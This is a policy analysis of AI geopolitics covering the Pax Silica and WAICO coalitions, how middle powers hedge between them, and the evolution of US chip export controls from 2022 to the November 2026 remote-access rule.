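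Data centres divide control among more parties. A government in the Gulf can control the land, the electricity and the law, but the American government can refuse the next shipment of chips, and the company that operates the building can switch off a customer. Capri (2026), in *The AI race isn’t about models, it’s about infrastructure*, argues that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls this infrastructure. Events so far mostly support this argument. Huawei reportedly tried to export small numbers of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, and Rhodium Group says the efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash. It is unclear whether that threat will still work once Huawei has chips to spare.

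Software for programming chips is the layer of AI most like the internet's base, because it has a network effect. Developers have spent nearly two decades writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and each new library makes CUDA more attractive to the next developer. Nobody owns the Internet Protocol, so no government can withhold it, but Nvidia owns CUDA and designed it for its own chips. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy those chips has to move its work to another system, such as Huawei's CANN. A laboratory that moved alone would suffer badly, but if export controls force hundreds to move together, they can build a second network with its own libraries and trained engineers. Tools such as PyTorch, an open-source framework, narrow the gap by letting a developer describe a model once and run it on several kinds of chip, though getting good performance still takes work on each.

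Models have only a weak network effect. A lawyer's AI assistant doesn't get better at drafting contracts when more people use it. Rhodium Group notes that companies can change models far more easily than hardware, and that many already run several at once. Models are hard to divide because anyone can copy published weights, whereas the internet's base holds together because users want to stay connected. Users have no comparable reason to keep the world's models together, so if developers stopped publishing their weights, little would prevent a split.

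Applications are already divided, along much the same lines as internet services. In China, for example, Apple uses Alibaba's models. A Chinese iPhone owner loses little if the phone rewrites an email with Qwen, one of those models. But an application that connects people, such as a messaging service or a marketplace, loses value when a government stops it from operating across the border.

A standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so countries have strong reasons to share standards, but they don't always agree on which ones. Rhodium Group describes a current dispute over the upper part of the 6 GHz radio band, which future factory robots and other connected machines may use. China assigned it to mobile networks, and Brazil, India and EU countries have signalled that they will follow. The United States gave the whole band to Wi-Fi and is more isolated, since among major markets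 only Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have aligned with it. Standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with other software, could matter even more. If agents from different companies must deal with each other, AI will gain the kind of network effect that models now lack. Legal rules can spread in a similar way. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) describes how American, European and Chinese approaches spread abroad through contracts, standards bodies and cloud services.

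### Can hardware split while models stay porous?

A Caixin Global article published in September 2026 argues that the internet divided at the surface but never at the base, and that AI may do the reverse. It predicts that hardware will split into two ecosystems, because governments can count chips and stop them. It expects models to keep crossing borders, because governments cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded and would struggle to detect distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The article concludes that everyone would pay for duplicate infrastructure without getting the security that was supposed to justify it.

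The prediction about hardware is broadly right, but it overstates how tight the barrier is. Smugglers have brought chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. Hardware still leaks more slowly than models do, because smugglers have to move each chip physically, while someone who downloads a model can make a thousand copies the same day.

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer can decline to publish the next set. The old copies would keep working but fall further behind the frontier every month. *The Week* argues in an opinion article that countries are already closing off models, with American laboratories refusing service to users in rival countries and China blocking foreign models. These restrictions are imperfect, but they show that access to the strongest closed models is much easier to restrict than access to open ones.

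Governments could keep foreign models out of some sectors without policing every developer and business. Caixin's article also says that restricting the use of foreign models would require such policing, but that is true only of a total ban. With Huawei, governments told a small number of licensed telephone companies what they could install, and never tried to remove its equipment from every home and office. They could do the same with banks, power companies and government departments, and leave everybody else alone. Chen Liang, a professor at Singapore Management University, thinks it highly probable that both the United States and China will require domestic models in critical infrastructure. If he is right, a country could exclude foreign models from its power grid while its advertising agencies continued to use them.

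A hardware split provides some security, though it is debatable whether the benefit justifies two sets of factories. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023, and that leading Chinese developers themselves blame a shortage of compute. Even a short lag can matter in cyber defence, and a country short of chips cannot offer a model to its whole population, however good the model is.

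Caixin's article ends by predicting that hardware will divide further if China masters advanced lithography. Washington would then lose much of its power to assign China an access tier, because China would have another source of the best chips, but the two supply chains would be more separate than before. In satellite navigation, BeiDou freed China from dependence on GPS, but phones kept using both systems. Customers could also use both countries' chips if programmers can easily move their work between Nvidia's and Huawei's. If they cannot, a customer who buys from one side will find it expensive to buy from the other later.

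## The American and Chinese coalitions and the countries between them

The United States and China are both recruiting countries that cannot build frontier AI alone. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from mines to data centres. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to spread AI technology and develop common rules for it. Pax Silica is a statement of intentions with no legal force, while WAICO is a treaty organisation, though it has barely started work. Commentators still tend to treat the two as rival clubs of the same kind.

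### What Pax Silica members promise

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026): the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes the Netherlands. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the Netherlands among ten partners that joined at a second summit in June 2026. Some reporters probably counted governments that attended the launch without signing. The Dutch signature matters more than most because ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, is a Dutch company.

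ITIF counted 25 signatories to Pax Silica by August 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the EU, India and two Gulf states as members, along with countries such as Argentina and Kazakhstan that are of interest mainly for their minerals.

Under the Declaration, which NE Global reprints in full, members intend to coordinate how they enforce their rules on sensitive technology. They also intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment, act against dumping by state-backed producers, and build only data centres and networks that are free from control by "countries or entities of concern", though the text does not name China. In return, members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

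That promise is the closest Pax Silica comes to creating an access tier, but it is a weak one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it a reversal of the three-tier chip rule that Washington dropped in May 2025, and notes that the offer has no licensing requirements yet. This also means that nobody has written down how many chips a member can expect, or how soon. The United States still decides on chip exports through its licensing system, and signing the Declaration gives a country no legal claim to a shipment.

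Members may not all have agreed to the same text. The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration* is milder than the original. It leaves out a paragraph about President Trump and calls dependencies "excessive" rather than "coercive". It also drops the phrase about countries of concern, so members promise only to build "trusted" networks. It is unclear which governments signed which version. A government that accepted only the milder text has promised much less about keeping Chinese equipment out.

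The practical benefits are modest so far. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) describes Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University, and Pax Pass, a platform to help AI supply-chain goods move across borders. According to Tanner and colleagues, a pilot of such a platform will start with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and other members can join later if it works. The platform would certify where chips and minerals came from and speed up their shipment.

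The State Department also announced in March 2026 that it planned to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The full sum would be only a twentieth of the estimated cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in small American carriers' networks. Investment from companies and sovereign wealth funds could eventually make the fund much larger, but for now a member gains mainly goodwill, which may or may not help when it applies for chips.

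### The looser AI Opportunity Statement

At the June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate text, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. It is easily confused with the Declaration because both came out of Pax Silica meetings and many governments signed both. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that Bahrain signed the statement although Pax Silica had not formally admitted the country.

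The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mostly about domestic AI policy. Signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, plan joint research on energy and minerals, and hope to attract investment in data centres. They will also "explore opportunities" to export their AI technology together. The statement contains nothing about countries of concern, investment screening or the enforcement of export controls. A signatory could therefore buy Huawei chips without breaking any promise in it, although this would surely annoy American officials.

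Neither the statement nor the Declaration has a clause about joining other organisations. Washington later considered imposing a new condition that signatories could not also belong to a Chinese-led body.

### WAICO and digital sovereignty

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony. According to the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026).

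On the first day, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a global AI co-operation body. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed.

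Signing a treaty usually creates few duties for a country until it ratifies the treaty. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China became the first country to ratify the treaty creating WAICO. The organisation was then still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO could therefore eventually bind its members in a way that Pax Silica cannot, but in practice it did not yet bind them more tightly.

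It is also unclear what the WAICO agreement would bind its members to. Kazakhstan's government, a founding member, has published a legal summary of it. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), the summary covers civilian cooperation, narrowing technological gaps and common approaches to safety and standards. It mentions no commitments to share data, provide compute, buy particular products or transfer controlled technology. On this evidence, joining WAICO does not entitle a country to Chinese chips, just as joining Pax Silica does not entitle it to American ones.

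China's offer consists mostly of training and assistance. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) lists President Xi's promises: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI application centres with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries. The Chinese government can change these pledges, but they match what governments say they want. Tanner and colleagues report that in more than 1,500 written submissions collected by the organisers of a July 2026 UN meeting on AI, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most others put safety first. A ministry without engineers gets more from a few dozen training places than from a vague promise of access to the full stack.

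The organisation is based on the doctrine of digital sovereignty. In a position paper for a UN meeting in July 2026, China argued that countries should respect each other's digital sovereignty and have the right to choose their own path of technological development. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the idea to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying AI abroad. The doctrine appeals both to governments that dislike outside criticism of their censorship and to democracies that resent decisions made in Washington. It also makes an American demand for exclusive loyalty look like an infringement of countries' rights.

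The United States also offers its allies sovereignty in AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) rejects global governance and promises to supply allies with "sovereign AI technologies". It presents international regulators as the threat to a country's independence and American equipment as the remedy. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the Trump administration opposes working through international bodies on AI frameworks but still talks to allies about particular harms.

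One way to compare the two offers is by what a country would keep if its supplier turned hostile. Downloaded weights and installed chips keep working, at least until the chips wear out, but access to a model rented over a network can end in a day, as it did for foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026. By this measure, a country's sovereignty depends much more on whether it holds the weights and chips or rents access than on which coalition it joins.

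### Kazakhstan and the letter about choosing

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, the first Central Asian country to do so. A few weeks later its deputy prime minister and AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. As of late August, it was the only country known to have joined both.

For Kazakhstan, this was normal diplomacy. It borders both Russia and China, and its official policy is to keep useful relations with every major power. It also had reasons to want each membership. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* mentions venture investment, data centres, access to computing resources and programmes with leading universities.

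Kazakhstan has a lot to offer in exchange. The Times of Central Asia reports that it mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. A mining company there plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, with Mitsubishi as a long-term buyer. China currently dominates the supply of such minerals.

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department told the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose between the American coalition and its rival. Washington planned to exclude countries from its coalition if they also joined the other one (Reuters, *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, quotes the letter's central line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing."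 The officials who drafted the letter did not name China, and they called the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription".

The choice of recipients is odd because most of the draft's argument concerns the duties of Pax Silica members, but the list of 35 came from the looser statement, whose signatories had promised hardly anything. Bahrain, for instance, would have received a warning about members' duties even though Pax Silica had not admitted it.

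Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the text would change first, although some headlines implied that it had already gone out. On 17 August, Diarra (2026), in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*, described it as unsent. On 21 August, The Times of Central Asia noted that the State Department had not publicly adopted the position. It is still unclear whether Washington sent the letter later.

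It is also hard to tell whether the threat had any effect. WAICO had 38 signatories in both mid-August and November. The report may have scared countries off, but November's figure is for "founding members", a group that may have closed. The earlier growth is little evidence either way, since at least eight of the nine new members had signed two weeks before the story broke.

In November the State Department held what it called a founders' retreat. There, the seven countries that launched Pax Silica, plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. None of these is about exclusive membership. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did the EU, so Kazakhstan's absence is poor evidence of punishment. The meeting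 looks more like the start of an inner circle. If so, Washington may have found an easier way to deal with members it does not fully trust, by leaving them in the outer group and doing the sensitive work without them.

That approach would fit what Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said in January 2026 when asked about countries close to China. He distinguished minerals from semiconductor manufacturing and said some issues were more sensitive than others. A uranium mine can supply American reactors while its owner attends meetings in Shanghai, but there would be a real conflict if Kazakhstan ran American chips in a data centre where Chinese engineers also worked.

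### Singapore, the European Union and India

Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that states will not choose sides but will manage their dependencies at each layer of the technology, from minerals to legal norms. The membership lists seem to contradict this. The coalitions have 25 and 38 members and only one known member in common, which suggests that nearly every member did choose a side. Her argument fits better with what countries buy, build and sign outside the coalitions.

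In its formal commitments, Singapore is about as closely aligned with the United States as a country can be. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch and the San Francisco Declaration eleven months later, and its data centres depend on how Washington licenses chips. Yet AI Singapore, a national research programme that makes language models for Southeast Asia, also uses Chinese technology. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore gave up nothing to do this, because the weights were free to download and no Pax Silica text forbids their use.

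The EU is hedging against the United States more than between the two rivals. It signed the Declaration on 25 June 2026, about a week after a G7 summit at which President Macron complained about the cut-off of American models. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and notes that the Commission had just adopted a package including a second Chips Act to build up European chipmaking. These aims are compatible because Europe cannot make leading AI chips now and needs good relations with those who can while it tries to change that. The risk is that the attempt takes decades or never succeeds, and Europe remains dependent.

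India was not a launch member of the American coalition but joined within months. The Carnegie Endowment notes American concern about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology, as well as India's wish to develop its own AI. India stayed out of China's WAICO but kept a channel to China open by hosting the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. There, the United States, the EU, Britain, China, Iran and Russia signed the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text that MeriTalk describes as covering seven areas, including access to AI resources and trusted AI. American officials used the same summit to reject global governance. To get both rivals to sign, India had to accept a text so general that it committed nobody to much.

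All three hedge in ways that membership rules do not reach. Kazakhstan was unusual because it hedged in public, with a signature.

### When exclusive membership pays

As a hypothetical example, suppose a country can align with the United States alone, join both coalitions, or stay out of both. Good standing with Washington brings chips worth C. Cheap Chinese models and assistance are worth M, half from models that anyone can download and half from training and projects for WAICO members. If the country joins both coalitions, Washington punishes it with probability p, in which case it loses the chips and a further 5 units in cancelled investment.

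Assume first that exclusive alignment is strict and rules out Chinese models altogether. The country's expected payoffs are then:

- C if it aligns,
- M + (1 − p)C − 5p if it joins both,
- M/2 if it stays out.

Aligning beats joining both when p is greater than M/(C + 5). It beats staying out when C is greater than M/2.

| Situation | C | M | Align | Join both | Stay out | Aligning is best when |
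|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chips matter most | 10 | 4 | 10 | 14 − 15p | 2 | p is above 27% |
| Chinese models improve | 10 | 8 | 10 | 18 − 15p | 4 | p is above 53% |
| Chips are easy to get elsewhere | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 − 8p | 2 | p is above 50% |
| Both changes together | 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 − 8p | 4 | never |
| As in the top row, but Washington may cut off loyal members too (30% chance) | 10 | 4 | 7 | 11 − 12p | 2 | p is above 33% |

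For a country whose economy depends on data centres, C might be 30. With M at 4, aligning would be the better choice once p, the chance of punishment, passed 11%. This is roughly Singapore's position, and it helps explain why a country can be very careful about what it signs even if Washington has never punished anyone. Kazakhstan has less to lose in chips. Its p is probably also low, because Washington would hurt its own uranium supply by retaliating broadly.

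In the bottom row, a 30% chance of arbitrary cut-off takes 3 units from a loyal member's payoff but raises the threshold for exclusive loyalty only from 27% to 33%. Unreliability matters much more when other factors also make alignment less attractive. With C at 3 and M at 4, the same chance of cut-off would reduce the payoff from aligning to 2.1, barely better than staying out.

The State Department's draft also stopped short of demanding strict alignment. It concerned only membership, so a country could leave WAICO and keep downloading Qwen. In the top-row case, the aligned country would then keep 2 of its 4 units from China. Aligning would therefore be worth 12 and would beat joining both once p passed about 13%. Most countries give up little by accepting exclusive membership. An American rule against using Chinese models would make them give up much more, and many more countries would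 presumably refuse it.

The example's least realistic assumption is that p is fixed. Washington can expel one country without shrinking Pax Silica much. If ten members joined WAICO in the same month, expelling them all would remove a large part of the membership, so each of the ten would expect to avoid expulsion. Kazakhstan was exposed partly because it was alone. Washington therefore has a reason to act early, while there is only one case to deal with, which may be why a single signature led to a letter for 35 countries.

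### Options for middle powers

Middle powers, states with some economic or technical weight that cannot build frontier AI alone, have options beyond picking a coalition. Policymakers and analysts discuss four broad strategies.

**Alignment with guarantees** means that the country commits to one supplier and asks for firm terms in return, such as a fixed number of chips a year, notice before any restriction, or a copy of a model's weights on its own soil. This would get it the best technology soonest. But the guarantees would be hard to enforce, because no court could make the United States ship chips that a later administration had decided to withhold. A guarantee is most believable when the country has something the supplier needs, as Kazakhstan does with uranium and the Netherlands does with ASML. A country with nothing comparable is the least likely to get a reliable guarantee, even though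 it needs one most.

Under pooled capacity, several countries buy chips and build data centres together. Even if every country outside the United States and China joined, the pool would be small beside the American total, though large enough for serious research and public services. Members would have to agree on where to build and who gets computing time when it is scarce, and governments find such agreements difficult even on cheaper projects. Pooling might improve their bargaining position, but they would still buy most of their chips from Nvidia, so the chokepoint would remain.

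A country can train a national model, usually by adapting an open-weight one, as Singapore did. This can work very well for local languages, law and government services. Few countries have enough chips to train a frontier model from scratch, and any that trained one would have to train another when it fell behind. Local companies will use whichever foreign model is best, and a government that forces them to use a weaker domestic one harms its own economy.

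**Relying on open weights** is the cheapest strategy, and it was good value in 2026 because the best open models were so close to the frontier. But a country that uses them depends on others continuing to publish. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the export limits that Beijing is considering would hurt that country directly. Open weights also reduce its dependence on American model developers far more than its dependence on American hardware.

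Countries can combine these strategies fairly easily, and for many the most attractive mix is to run open-weight models from any country on American chips. The Pax Silica texts don't currently rule this out. But the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement agreed to support "trusted" models, open and closed, without defining the word. If Washington ever defines it to exclude Chinese models and makes compliance a condition of buying chips, countries that now hedge by downloading open models would face in practice the choice that the draft letter described.

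## How the United States ranks countries for access to AI chips

Since Pax Silica membership doesn't entitle a country to American chips, its actual rank depends on licensing rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS has changed these rules repeatedly since October 2022, and countries in the middle of the ranking have found it hardest to determine their position.

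### What an exporter has to check

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's power, its destination, the buyer's owner and the intended use.

BIS measures a chip's computing power as total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by choosing which speed to quote.

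BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. The most important for AI chips is D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Ownership can override location, so a Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese under these rules if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Beijing. BIS can also require a licence for a particular use anywhere in the world if the seller knows about that use.

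An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, depending on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse by default, while under "case-by-case review" they consider each application on its merits. The rules still apply after a chip's first sale, so a Malaysian company may need American permission to resell one to a buyer in a neighbouring country.

### The line around China, 2022 and 2023

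The export controls of 7 October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that had both high processing speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on it. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips.

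BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and relied on processing performance and performance per area of silicon. BIS also required licences for countries that might pass chips on to China, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. From 17 November 2023 it also applied the headquarters test, which stopped Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary and has lasted longer than most later measures.

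### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a plan to sort every country into three tiers of access to AI chips. The plan, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also put controls on the weights of some closed models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares the three tiers to first class, coach and no ticket.

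| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit on chips for companies based in the tier |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen | A national cap, with exemptions |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

Each second-tier country could import 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. OpenAI alone was using about 34 times as many by the end of 2025. Three exemptions softened the cap:

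- **Small orders.** A buyer could get up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the national total.
- **Approved local companies.** A company from a second-tier country could apply for "national validated end user" status, which would let it build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It had to meet strict security standards and cut its supply-chain ties with China.
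- **Approved first-tier companies.** These could build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and three quarters in the first tier overall, with no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

CSIS warns that the caps would shrink as chips improved, because a cap equivalent to 49,901 H100s would allow only 21,987 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,192 GB300s. This is slightly misleading, since the smaller number of new chips would do the same amount of work. But a capped country's share of the world's compute would have shrunk, because everyone without a cap would have kept buying.

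### The case for tiers and the objections

Before the Diffusion Rule, BIS mostly tried to stop individual shipments to particular buyers. But it cannot watch every warehouse and data centre in more than a hundred countries, and when a country has far more chips than it needs, some can be diverted to buyers in China. Caps reduce that surplus. The tiers would also have kept the largest clusters, and therefore frontier model training, in countries that Washington trusted to protect both the chips and the model weights. Second-tier countries could still have had large data centres if approved companies ran them.

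The harm to those countries would supposedly have been small, since over three quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the rest of the first tier. CSIS replies that this overall figure obscures the effect on countries that had invested heavily in data centres. Malaysia had about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023, and analysts projected about 3,500 megawatts by 2027, nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. Based on Sastry and colleagues' power figure for a large H100 cluster, all the chips allowed under Malaysia's national cap would have needed about 62 megawatts. American cloud companies could have filled some of the remaining space, subject to the 7% limit. Owners who had borrowed to build would still have had to repay their loans on half-empty buildings.

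CSIS also thinks the rule would have damaged American influence. Washington would have told friendly governments that they had to stay about a generation behind, however much they invested. They might then have pooled their money to develop less advanced chips that were good enough for most purposes. The weights rule exempted published models, which gave these countries another reason to work with open models, where Chinese developers are strong. CSIS concedes that the exemption would have been hard to use, because a second-tier developer would have had to rent compute for a very large training run and could hardly have proved in advance that it would publish the result.

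Rhodium Group's research on Huawei's success in selling 5G equipment abroad makes the worry about lost markets more concrete. But Huawei has exported few chips so far, because of American threats and because it has few to spare. The objection is therefore more convincing about the 2030s than about the choices a Malaysian company has today.

Nobody knows whether the caps would have worked, because BIS never enforced them. CSIS reasonably argues that they could survive only if complying cost less than switching suppliers, other chips remained much less efficient, and China progressed more slowly than Washington expects. A system that depends on all three is fragile, but a government that expects AI to become decisive within two or three years might accept that, since it would need the tiers to last only that long.

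### From worldwide caps to case-by-case sales

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. BIS took eighteen months to formally rescind the original rule.

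The delay left some exporters unsure whether the headquarters test of November 2023 still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of that test into a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), which BIS then stopped enforcing. If the test no longer applied, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy the best American chips without a licence.

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned buyers anywhere outside the United States. Legitimate data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The guidance created no new rule, but BIS had left exporters unsure for a year about one of its most important existing ones.

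Meanwhile it had relaxed the controls on China itself. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of some chips to buyers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory can transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has better memory, is within both limits, but the B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high.

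The seller must also show that exports to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test, in the United States, a sample from each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States before going to China. Buyers must screen their customers, and applicants must list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

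These conditions still allow large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, about ten times as many as the Diffusion Rule's national cap would have allowed India through 2027. American officials could refuse, and Beijing may not want Chinese companies to buy American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy is ambiguous and hard to enforce, and that it gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

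The change did not extend to Chinese companies abroad. A Beijing company could get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS may have wanted to keep chips out of places where ownership is easy to disguise, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple ranking of countries by trust.

### Remote access and the five named countries

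Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid most of these restrictions by renting computing power remotely, which required no licence because no chip was exported. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network.

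BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case. A data-centre operator that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence, even if the chips are not moved.

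"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would draw roughly one megawatt. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", which share workloads and data, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

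The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. But the same chips can also train a language model, so how well the exemption works depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is doing.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American parent don't need this licence if the seller files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has threatened import restrictions and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion.

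At the same time, BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier country-based licences, which cover parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, among other places. The ranking is now much simpler for most governments. Poland, which the Diffusion Rule had left out of its first tier, can now buy chips on the same basis as Japan.

The change was bad for Singapore. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, but BIS put it on the same list as Brazil, which had signed up to China's WAICO. American licensing officials evidently care less about which bloc a country belongs to than about where they think its chips might go next.

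### A Malaysian data centre under each rule

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company wants to buy 5,000 H100s and lease 2,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Beijing company that trains language models. The subsidiary could also try to buy chips itself.

| Rules | Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips | It leases 2,000 to the subsidiary | Subsidiary buys its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No licence | No licence | No licence |
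| November 2023 | No licence | No licence | Licence, probably refused |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, never enforced) | Would use a tenth of Malaysia's cap | Would put "validated" status at risk | Licence, probably refused |
| May 2025 | No licence | No licence | Licence, though some exporters were unsure |
| January 2026 | No licence | No licence | Licence, probably refused, though its parent may apply for H200s in China |
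| May 2026 | No licence | No licence | Licence requirement confirmed |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence | Licence | Licence, probably refused |

From November 2023, the obvious option for a Chinese company was to rent chips bought by a Malaysian one, and many made similar arrangements. Analysts cited by CSIS in early 2025 expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That is several hundred times the power that the new limit allows, though some of the capacity may be used for the exempt recommender systems.

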